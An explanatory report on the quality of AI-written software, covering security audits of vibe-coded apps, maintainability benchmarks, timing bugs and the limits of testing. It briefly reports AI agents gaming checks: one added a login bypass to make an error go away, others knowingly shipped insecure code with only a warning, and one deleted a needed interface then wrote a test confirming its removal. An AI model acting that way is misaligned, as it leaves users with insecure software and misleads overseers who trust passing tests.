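Benchmark tasks can't show how common flaws are in the software people use. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 open-source applications written almost entirely by AI agents, and audited a random 200 of the web applications that were online. They found at least one flaw in 91% of the audited applications. They confirmed 1,186 flaws in total and rated the severity of about two thirds as high or critical. The study didn't include comparable human-written applications, so it can't show whether using AI made the software less secure.

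The most common problem was broken access control, which affected 64 percent of the applications. The missing ownership check in the bank's program is an example. Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5 percent of the flaws to security rules that nobody had stated in the request. The absence of these rules often had no visible effect on the application. Another 9.3 percent of the flaws arose when an agent added a protection in one place but not in others. In one application, new features required an access key but 11 older entry points did not.

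A further 8.4 percent came from repairs that weakened a protection to make an error go away. One agent dealt with a login error by adding a way to bypass the login. This change would pass a test that checked only whether users could log in.

Deng and colleagues then tested how often the same flaws would recur. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw was introduced and had an agent redo the original task. They ran each task three times with each of eight combinations of model, instructions and supporting software. The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those 434 (20.7 percent), the agent explicitly recognised the risk but delivered insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

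The agents may have noticed the risk in more runs without mentioning it. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, reports that agents recognised the flaws they had introduced in 69.9 percent of cases. Many of these flaws were copies, and the agents attributed 76.5 percent of their choices to following other code in the project. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

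In Deng and colleagues' experiment, how often the flaw returned depended heavily on the instructions. With a short, non-expert request, it returned in 25.7 percent of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production reduced this to 11.0 percent, and adding security instructions instead reduced it to 11.9 percent. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped. A detailed technical request raised the rate to 45.7 percent, apparently because the agent followed it too literally.

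These effects are much larger than those of the hints in SusVibes. The models were newer, and the SusVibes agent already had a general reminder about security, so a hint had less to add. Deng and colleagues also report only whether the flaw returned, so their figures would not show whether some of the safer versions stopped working properly, as happened in SusVibes.

### AI models as flaw-finders

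AI models have also become good at finding flaws, which makes security easier to check. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in decades-old code. By May 2026, models without restricted access could do this too. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5, which is generally available, comparable to Claude Mythos at this task.

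Finding security flaws fits Wei's account of tasks that AI should learn quickly. Finding a flaw can take an expert weeks, but checking that an exploit works may take seconds. People don't have to trust the model's reasoning if they can see the exploit work.

Deng and colleagues had AI agents audit each of the 200 applications four times, which produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and excluding flaws that people had introduced left 2,125 possible flaws. After another agent examined whether each one was exploitable and tried to demonstrate it harmlessly on the live application, 1,287 remained. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 1,186, or 92 percent. The original reports contained many false alarms, but the automatic check removed most of them.

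It is harder to measure what the agents missed. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the AI reports and found no new flaws, so Deng and colleagues estimate a miss rate below 15 percent. But that figure is an upper bound on the share of applications in which a researcher would find another flaw, and it can't account for flaws that both the agents and the researchers missed. The agents also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure application, but many of those flaws were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen descriptions of them.

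Results are less impressive on *DeepsecBench*, a benchmark from the web hosting company Vercel that scores models on how many flaws they find and how many of their reports are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol led the July 2026 ranking with a combined score of 35.58, presumably out of 100, so even the best model missed many flaws or raised many false alarms.

Better flaw-finding raises r in the formula above, but a search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that an application is secure. If 91 percent of applications have a flaw and a search catches 95 percent of the flawed ones, an application it clears still has a 34 percent chance of having one. An AI auditor may also miss the same kinds of flaws as the AI that wrote the code. Deng and colleagues used Claude Code to audit applications it had written, though they added a second auditor from another company and human checks to reduce this risk.

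Some security questions also can't be answered from the code. An AI auditor can notice that `transfer` doesn't check who owns the account, but it can't work out whether the bank wants to let parents move money out of their children's accounts. Attackers can use the same models as the bank and search for vulnerabilities again whenever a better model appears, so the bank would have to keep repeating its own search for as long as the software is in use.

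## How hard the code will be to change

The bank's website, phone app, scheduled payments and refund screen all need to refuse a transfer that the source account can't cover. One programmer might make all four call `transfer`. Another might copy the check from `transfer`, `source.balance >= amount`, into each of the four. Both versions allow and refuse the same transfers, so every test gives the same result for both.

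Then the bank introduces an overdraft of 200, and the check has to become `source.balance + 200 >= amount`. A programmer edits one line in the first version but has to find and edit all four copies in the second. If they find one and have a 10 percent chance of overlooking each of the others, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one copy will still reject overdrafts.

A program's maintainability therefore comes down to the cost of future changes:

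expected cost = sum over possible changes of (probability of the change × cost of making it)

Running today's program reveals neither quantity. The sum also depends on which changes are eventually needed. If the bank only ever wanted to relax the rule for staff refunds, separate copies might be the easier design.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that in classic studies of code review, about 75 percent of comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, and the rest concerned functional defects.

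### Automatic stand-ins

Since nobody can measure future costs directly, engineers use tools that measure the text of the code. The best-known measure is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. For a flowchart of the function with N boxes and E arrows:

complexity = E − N + 2

The flowchart of `transfer` has three arrows and three boxes (the check, the two updates and the end), so its complexity is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. Counting the decisions and adding one gives the same result. Fixing the bug by adding a second `if` to reject negative amounts would raise the complexity to 3, which is a worse score.

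Other tools look for duplicated code. SonarQube, a widely used static analyzer, usually counts a block as duplicated only if at least 10 statements or 100 words and symbols repeat, so it would miss the four copies of the bank's one-line check.

Code smells are patterns, such as an overlong function, that suggest code needs restructuring. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measures code with CodeHealth, which scores each file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for more than 25 kinds of smell. The paper cites earlier work showing that CodeHealth correlates with maintenance costs and the risk of defects, and that it outperformed two rival measures on a maintainability benchmark. The lead author works for CodeScene, which developed CodeHealth.

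Correlations like these are hard to interpret because big files tend to have more smells, branches and bugs. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) found that complexity measures carried little information after controlling for size.

The measures become less reliable when someone optimises for them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested a loop that repeatedly gives a model the analyzer's warnings about its code. The number of warnings fell, but a judge model rated the resulting code lower for every model tested. The judge may have been wrong, but a falling warning count isn't enough to show that code has become easier to change.

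### Making the next change

A more direct check is to make the later changes and see how they go. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark of 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes a program for the first checkpoint of a problem. At each later checkpoint, it receives a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, and the tests are hidden, so the agent has to choose the design itself.

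One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have to rewrite much of it.

The benchmark measures verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. It also measures structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

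mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, their combined mass is also 200, so erosion is 50 percent.

None of the 15 models passed every test on any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When the earlier tests aren't counted, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1 percent.

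Erosion rose in 77 percent of the attempts and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for new command-line options. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last. Some of that increase would have happened even with clean code, since the programs were growing and the later requirements may have been harder.

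Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects and tried giving agents instructions about quality.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, average | 0.68 | 0.44 | |
| GPT-5.5, told only to solve the problem | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, also told to avoid sloppy patterns | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Open-source projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 | |

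On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as the open-source projects' code and 2.3 times as verbose. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Erosion also grew about five times as fast in the agents' code, but that figure compares checkpoints, which always add a feature, with randomly chosen commits, many of which are probably much smaller.

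The instructions listed patterns to avoid. The three GPT models that received them produced code with 34 to 58 percent less erosion and 28 to 36 percent less verbosity. GPT-5.5's erosion fell below the open-source average. But the code generally kept getting worse at about the same rate, roughly 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4's code was better at the end than at the start.

A better start still helps. At that rate, GPT-5.5's 28-point reduction in erosion equals about 21 checkpoints of decline, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight checkpoints. GPT-5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with the instructions, possibly because of them, though GPT-5.3 Codex solved just as many. Kadam found that asking for quality in a single request increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model. Kadam used different tasks and measures, but the result is a reason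 not to assume that asking for clean code produces it.

*SWE-CI* starts from existing human code instead. Each of its 100 tasks takes a real project at one point in its history and asks AI agents to bring it to a later point, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. One agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. Another implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. After each round i, the code gets a score aᵢ. A score of 1 means that it passes as many tests as the later human version, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means that it passes fewer tests than at the start. The overall score is a weighted average:

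EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

If γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Both average 0.6, but with γ = 2 the second agent's EvoScore is 0.73. This weighting is meant to reward agents whose early work makes later work easier.

Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded half. But Chen and colleagues did not let the agents run tests, which would have alerted them to many of these breakages. Agents are therefore probably better at maintenance in normal use than these figures suggest.

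The study also shows how much a comparison of model and human code can depend on the measure. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models usually beat the human code on Pylint's score, which reflects conventions such as line length and naming. But all 20 usually did worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account.

### Separating the code from the maintainer

An agent with a high EvoScore may write code that is easy to extend, or it may just be good at extending messy code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by keeping the maintainer the same and changing who wrote the code it inherited.

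Researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. For each task, they removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and did not already complete the original task. The same model then attempted that task once on the human code and once on the agent's.

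In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64.3 percent of those successes built on human code. With only one run per condition, chance must have decided many individual cases, but it is unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

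The researchers then tested whether standard measures of the inherited code could predict which version would lead to success. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, nesting, length and vocabulary did not predict it, though the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect is possible. The only feature that predicted success was a change in how the code handled errors or invalid input, such as returning an empty value where the human version raised an error. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

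This result casts doubt on the automatic measures, but it also makes the experiment harder to interpret. Code that handles errors differently behaves differently, even if it passes the same tests. The tests for the follow-up task came from the human project, so they may depend on how the human code handles errors. The models may also have seen the human code in training. Either would make human code appear easier to extend than it is. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also several generations old.

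### Evidence from real projects

Nobody can rerun a project's history without AI to see what would have happened. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, estimated this by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among adopters − change among similar non-adopters

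If complexity rose by 50 points among adopters and 10 among the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 40 points. That estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. They followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this assumption more plausible.

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and both stayed high. The increase in duplication was not statistically significant. Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from the projects getting bigger. With stricter controls for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9 percent higher than in comparable projects.

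He and colleagues also estimated whether complexity slowed later work. Their model implies that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the following month by about 39 percent. The paper gives 64.5 percent, apparently because of a sign error. The model's coefficient is −0.718, so doubling complexity multiplies lines added by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61. The paper's figure matches 2^0.718, which is 1.645. Lines added is a questionable measure of progress, since merging the bank's four checks into one would remove lines. The researchers suspect that some of the lost speed came from developers giving up on Cursor. Their data ends in August 2025, before the current generation of coding agents.

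In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified 484,366 problems in code that AI assistants had contributed to real projects. Code smells made up 89.3 percent of them. Of the problems they tracked over time, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) reports that the median density of code smells fell slightly over three successive eras, from 0.453 to 0.378 in Java projects and from 0.298 to 0.197 in Python projects. This is compatible with the increase in warnings after projects adopted Cursor, because a growing project can have more smells in total but fewer per line. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found no change in the number of large-scale design problems after Java projects adopted agents.

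In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 27 percent of developers said that about half or more of the changes they review reimplement something that already exists, much like the bank's copied check. Thirty-nine percent said this had become more common since AI began writing code, and 26 percent said it had become less common.

Improta and colleagues took human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects and had AI models write alternatives from the short descriptions in the code, which produced 787,562 pairs. The AI versions had roughly half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, so by those measures they look easier to maintain. This may not contradict *SlopCodeBench*, which measures the layers of additions that accumulate in code, because a function that a model writes once has no such layers.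 Some of the AI functions may also be simpler because they do less, since a short description rarely covers every special case.

Human code had more of the issues typical of old, much-modified projects, while AI code had more repetitive issues, such as parameters that a function never uses.

### When people extend AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* is a controlled trial with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI.

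The second group took about as long on AI-assisted code as on code written without AI, with results of similar quality. None of the differences was statistically significant. In the first phase, developers with an assistant had finished 30.7 percent faster at the median, so they apparently saved time without making the code noticeably harder for the next person to work on.

However, the trial could have missed a moderate negative effect. Only 75 people completed the second phase, though the researchers had calculated that they needed 128. With 75, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but a 57 percent chance for a difference of 0.5 and a 17 percent chance for 0.2. About half of all the participants took breaks, so many of the completion times were their own estimates.

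The trial took place in late 2024 and mostly tested assistants that complete code or answer questions in a chat. A professional developer chose what to keep and may have removed the clutter that agents leave when they work alone. Borg and colleagues also tested only one later change, whereas the decline in *SlopCodeBench* built up over several. The trial is good evidence that using AI doesn't necessarily make code much harder to maintain, but it provides little evidence about code that agents write and extend with hardly any human review.

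### Whether agents need readable code

If agents do the maintenance, it may not matter whether people find the code easy to read. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's website, describes the view that "source code is the new assembly code". Assembly code is a low-level form of a program that compilers can generate and programmers seldom read.

Comparing an agent's code to a compiler's output is of limited use because the two are changed differently. Programmers can ignore a compiler's output because they change the source code and generate the output again. An agent usually edits the existing code, so earlier design decisions remain. Generating the whole program again from its requirements would avoid this, but only if the requirements described everything users depend on, which they rarely do.

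The experiment by Patel and colleagues suggests that agents, too, find some code harder to build on. But it doesn't show that they need what people call readable code, because complexity and length didn't predict their failures. An agent might easily handle a 240-line function that a person would dread. It could still miss one of the bank's four checks, especially if each copy used different variable names. Even code that looks tidy can lead both people and agents to make mistakes when they change it.

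*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers. It bases this partly on the rise in the best scores on SWE-bench and its Verified subset, from under 2 percent to over 70 percent in about two years. Those scores measure whether patches pass tests, so they can't show that agents would notice problems the tests miss. In METR's study, maintainers rejected some working patches for poor code quality.

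People may also need to read code they aren't changing, for example to check that it complies with the law or to find out why it failed. And agents make mistakes during maintenance that their own tests don't reveal. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code, all seven models caused some previously passing test files to fail. In one task, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote a passing test to confirm that the interface was gone. One of the benchmark's existing test files exposed the mistake, but in a project without such a test, someone would have had to notice it by reading the change.

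## Errors that depend on timing

The bank serves many customers at once, so its program runs several threads, which are sequences of instructions that a computer carries out at the same time or in rapid alternation. Suppose an account holds 100 and two threads call `transfer` on it together, one to send 30 and the other to send 50. The line `source.balance -= amount` looks like a single step, but the computer reads the balance, subtracts the amount and writes the result back. The two threads can take turns like this:

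| Transfer of 30 | Transfer of 50 | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 | | 100 |
| | Reads 100 | 100 |
| Writes 70 | | 70 |
| | Writes 50 | 50 |

The account should end with 20 but holds 50, because the second write overwrote the first. The recipients still got 80 between them, so the accounts now hold 30 too much in total. Engineers call this a lost update. It is a kind of race condition, a fault whose result depends on the order in which threads run. Each transfer works correctly by itself, so the function passes every test that makes one transfer at a time.

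The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If `transfer` takes a lock before its first line and releases it after its last, the second transfer has to wait for the first. But the three original tests would all still pass if a programmer deleted the lock.

Locks can also cause a fault called deadlock. Suppose each account has its own lock. A transfer from Ana to Ben holds Ana's lock and waits for Ben's, while a transfer from Ben to Ana holds Ben's and waits for Ana's. Neither transfer can continue, and the program hangs.

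### How many orders there are

An interleaving is one possible order for the steps of simultaneous threads. For n threads of k steps each:

number of interleavings = (nk)! / (k!)^n

If each withdrawal is a read followed by a write, two withdrawals can interleave in 4! / (2!)² = 6 ways. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.55 trillion.

Four of the six interleavings of the two withdrawals lose an update, but the six are not equally likely, so repeating a test a few times may not expose the fault. A thread often runs thousands of instructions before another interrupts it, and the read and the write are only nanoseconds apart. On a lightly loaded machine, the first withdrawal will usually finish before the second begins, and running the test again will mostly repeat the same few orders.

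Engineers try to make a program's events happen in more orders by stress testing it, which means running it under heavy load for days or weeks. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) tracked 168 ways one event could come before another in a program whose threads share a queue of work. Stress testing covered no more than 20 percent of them in 8,192 runs, and later runs added none.

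### Choosing the order

A more effective approach is to control the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which thread runs next. Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can continue. At a few randomly chosen steps, it gives the running thread the lowest priority.

The number of these interruptions depends on the depth of the bug, d, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. The lost update has a depth of 2, because one transfer must read the balance before the other writes it, and must write its own result afterwards. The scheduler makes d − 1 interruptions. If k now stands for the total number of steps in all the threads:

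chance of finding the bug in one run ≥ 1 / (n × k^(d−1))

For two threads with 20 steps in total and a bug of depth 2, each run has at least a 1 in 40 chance of finding the bug. The probability that 119 independent runs all miss it is at most (39/40)^119, or about 5 percent, even though the steps can run in 184,756 orders. The formula gives only a minimum, and in the bank's case the chance is at least 1 in 20 because it doesn't matter which transfer the scheduler interrupts.

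Burckhardt and colleagues never triggered a known bug in pbzip2, a file-compression tool, in a million stress runs, but their scheduler triggered it in 70 percent of runs. The scheduler also found new bugs in Firefox and Internet Explorer, though the guarantee on its chance of finding a bug becomes weak for programs of that size. They counted 12 threads and roughly 3 million relevant steps in Firefox, so the guaranteed chance of finding a bug of depth 2 there would be only 1 in 36 million per run. They found the Firefox bug in runs set to look for depth 1, where the guaranteed chance is 1 in 12.

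The guarantee also assumes that the test has an input that can trigger the bug and an oracle that will detect it. For the bank, checking that the total balance stays the same would be enough. That check did not detect the theft by negative amounts, but it does detect the lost update, which raises the total from 100 to 130.

### How complicated real timing bugs are

The method depends on real bugs having a small depth, and there is good evidence that many do. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 timing bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. All but four needed no more than two threads, even though some of the programs ran hundreds. About 92 percent were certain to appear if a tester enforced the right order among at most four memory accesses or lock operations.

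Checking the possible orders of a few steps is a far smaller search than checking every interleaving. Two threads of 100 steps each have about 9 × 10^58 interleavings. But there are only about 147 million ways to pick two steps from each thread and put those four in a possible order, and a single run covers a great many of them.

Lu and colleagues could study only bugs that somebody had reported, explained clearly and fixed. A bug that needs five threads and a dozen accesses is harder to notice and explain, so such bugs are probably more common than their sample suggests. They also point out that enforcing a chosen order is difficult, because it requires controlling the program's input as well as its threads.

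*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in an operating system. Of the 200 bugs it analysed in the core of Linux, 98.5 percent needed no more than two threads. However, 27.5 percent appeared only when a particular interrupt occurred, meaning a hardware signal that makes the processor suspend its current work. Another 45 percent figure concerns the virtual machines normally used by Syzbot, the main automatic testing service for Linux. That share of the bugs could not appear there because the machines lacked the necessary hardware or settings, so trying every order of two threads would have missed them. The kernel's timing bugs remained in the code for an average of 1,258 days before someone fixed them, compared with 765 days for its bugs in general.

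### Race detectors

Some tools can find a timing fault without triggering it. A data race occurs when two threads access the same variable without proper synchronization, such as a shared lock, and at least one of them writes to it. A dynamic race detector monitors a program as it runs and reports such pairs of accesses. It could report the unprotected balance in `transfer` even if both transfers finished correctly, as long as the test ran them in different threads.

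Some data races are harmless, and a program can have a timing bug without a data race. Suppose a programmer takes a lock to check an account's balance, releases it, and takes it again to subtract the money. Two transfers of 80 can then both check a balance of 100, both pass, and both subtract, which leaves the account at −60. Every access happened under the lock, so there is no data race for a detector to report. The lock needed to be held from the check through the subtraction, but a detector cannot determine that.

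Firefox's JavaScript engine had a bug that depended on timing. The engine kept a list of loaded blocks of code, protected by a lock, and a separate flag recording whether the list was empty. One thread could remove the last block and pause before updating the flag. If a second thread added a block during the pause, the first would then wrongly mark the list as empty. The engine would skip a safety check and crash. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) found this bug with an AI agent.

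### Simulated and real clusters

Large databases run on several machines, so the order of events also depends on networks, disks and clocks. Deterministic simulation testing replaces these with simulated versions that take their random choices from a single starting number, the seed. The simulator can delay messages, corrupt data and stop machines. Running the same code with the same seed reproduces any failure exactly. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* equates one minute of running its simulator with days of real-world testing.

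TigerBeetle designed its database, which stores only accounts and the transfers between them, for this kind of testing. According to the company's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), all of the database code is deterministic, and the part that coordinates the system avoids using multiple threads. An ordinary program that uses threads throughout would need extensive changes, or a tool that controls its scheduler, to be tested this way.

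Jepsen is a firm that tests databases on real clusters. Its client programs send many requests at once while it crashes machines, cuts network links and changes clocks. A checker then searches for an order of the requests that could explain all the replies. For example, if an account starts with 100, withdrawals of 30 and 50 both succeed, and a later read returns 50, something is wrong, because either order of the withdrawals leaves 20. This check requires no information about what happened inside the database.

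TigerBeetle paid Jepsen to test its database. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, reports seven crashes and two safety issues. One safety issue was minor, and the other made queries with several conditions often leave out results. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why the company's own simulator missed the second issue. The simulator prepared its queries in advance and made each transfer match exactly one of them, so that it could check results by counting. Matching records therefore always sat next to each other, and the faulty code never had to skip between them. The bug did not depend on timing, so simulating millions more interleavings of these queries would not have exposed it. Jepsen sent more varied queries and compared the answers with its own model of the database, which took more than 1,600 lines of code.

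Tests of another database, ParticleDB, found a true lost update. *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) lists 96 issues, most of which needed only one server, one client and no faults, so they did not depend on competing clients. The last version tested still lost committed writes in normal operation and allowed lost updates at its strictest setting. Orkes, which makes ParticleDB and funded the work, says a later version fixes all the remaining issues. Jepsen describes ParticleDB as built "for and with AI", but there is no comparable database written without AI to show how much that mattered.

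Like other tests, Jepsen's tests can miss bugs, and their results depend on the checker. In October 2026, Jepsen fixed a major safety bug in part of its checker.

### Checking the design

Model checking explores every possible order of steps instead of a sample. An engineer writes a simplified model of the system and a property that must always hold, and a tool checks every state the model can reach. For the two withdrawals, the tool would try all six interleavings and print one that breaks the rule about the total balance. To save work, it explores each state only once, however many interleavings lead to it.

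Engineers at Amazon have used model checking since 2011, with the specification language TLA+. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes a fault in the design of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest sequence that exposed the fault had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it. By contrast, four memory accesses were enough for most of the bugs in Lu and colleagues' study, which came from individual programs rather than systems spread over many machines. By 2023, a search of Amazon's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to a presentation by Amazon Web Services (2023).

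The engineers describe their own experience and don't compare similar teams with and without model checking, so we can't tell from their account how many such faults a typical design contains. It is still strong evidence that these faults exist and that ordinary testing can miss them.

"Every state" means every state of the model in the configuration that the engineer chose. Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a post on a distributed systems blog, notes that checking takes little computation only for small configurations, such as three machines and values from 1 to 4. Such a check would miss a fault that needs a fourth machine, although a formal proof could cover any number of machines. The program can also differ from the model, because a programmer may implement a correct design wrongly or change the code later without updating the model. Metadata's *TLA-Verus* (2026) recommends trace validation,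 in which engineers record what the real program does and check that the model allows it, but this covers only the runs they record.

### How well AI models handle concurrent code

Evidence on AI models is limited because few benchmarks cover concurrent code (code whose threads run at the same time), and those mostly use small programs or older models.

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write concurrent Java programs for 115 problems, 43 from a textbook and 72 variants. They graded the programs with a model checker that runs the code and explores its interleavings, up to limits on depth and time. GPT-5 did best, passing 77 percent of the problems on its first attempt and 91 percent within three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 68 percent on its first attempt and Gemini 3 Pro passed 66 percent.

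These scores also reflect failures other than timing errors. Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures, 12 were deadlocks or race conditions. Another 15 were runs that ended early because of a problem in the checker or its environment, so some of those programs may have been correct. Huang and colleagues also inspected 115 programs that the grading had accepted and found nine faulty, including four that passed the wrong variables. The checker looked for deadlocks, races, crashes and similar errors, but not for wrong answers.

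Agents seem to have difficulty writing tests for concurrent code without specialised tools. *ConCovUp* (2026) reports that general coding agents are weak at this, and improves on them by adding tools that locate the memory threads share. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when agents searched for 100 bugs planted across five versions of a video encoder. A general agent that could control the scheduler found 46. Their own system, REINS, found 68 using records of which threads had used which variables.

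REINS has Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code, guess which order of events might cause a failure, and direct the scheduler towards it. The system then runs the program, so a wrong guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false report. Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with other methods on 1,500 planted bugs, allowing five hours for each program.

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| REINS | 769 |
| SURW, the best method without AI | 731 |
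| Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler, set to depth 10 | 489 |
| Random choice at every step | 439 |
| Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler, set to depth 3 | 413 |

The AI agent's lead over SURW is only 5 percent, and REINS used up to 153 million input tokens on a single program. At depth 3, the scheduler with the mathematical guarantee did worse than random choice, which is possible because the guarantee covers only the worst case and is very weak for programs this large. No method found much more than half of the bugs, partly because every method ran each program on a single input and some bugs needed a different one.

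REINS also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have confirmed and fixed three. These bugs are better evidence of its practical value than its small lead on planted bugs. But REINS detects only visible failures such as crashes and hangs, so it would miss the bank's lost update unless someone added a check on the balances.

There is even less evidence on repair. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with program analysis to fix data races in large Go code bases. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) also covers deadlocks and other timing bugs, but its benchmark has only 43 bugs. People also find these repairs hard. Lu and colleagues found that many of the developers' first fixes were wrong, and that only 20 of the 74 non-deadlock bugs were fixed by adding or changing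 locks. Ordinary tests are a poor way to check such a repair, because a test that failed once in 10,000 runs before the change will probably pass the next time whether or not the change fixed anything.

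## Inputs and conditions nobody foresaw

A test suite checks some of the situations its author imagined, but customers, other programs and failing machines also create situations the author didn't imagine. For example, a customer of the bank might leave the amount blank and press "Pay". If the page passes the blank to `transfer` as Python's empty value, `None`, the comparison `source.balance >= amount` stops the program with an error. If the page turns blanks into 0 instead, the bank tells the customer that a payment of 0 has succeeded.

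A bank opens accounts in yen, a currency without decimals. Its software has always converted amounts to hundredths before sending them to the payment network, so 30 euros becomes 3,000 cents. Every test in euros still passes, but the software also multiplies 3,000 yen by 100, and the network, which counts yen in whole units, pays out 300,000 yen.

### What a series of successes is worth

If test runs are a random sample of real use, they support a conclusion about uses that nobody tested. When a program fails on a share p of all uses, the chance that N independent uses all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

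(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

After N runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the program fails on less than about 3/N of its uses. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Establishing a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, however many possible inputs there are. At that bound, a bank that handles a million transfers a day could still have about one failure daily.

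The rule assumes that the program doesn't change, that the oracle notices every failure, and that the runs are independent draws from real use. The last assumption is usually the hardest to meet. Running 1,000 tests 3,000 times each doesn't count as three million runs, because most programs will give the same results every time. Three million random amounts in euros would be better, but they include no yen. If a share q of real use lies outside anything the tests can produce, the bound becomes roughly:

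failure probability < 3/N + q

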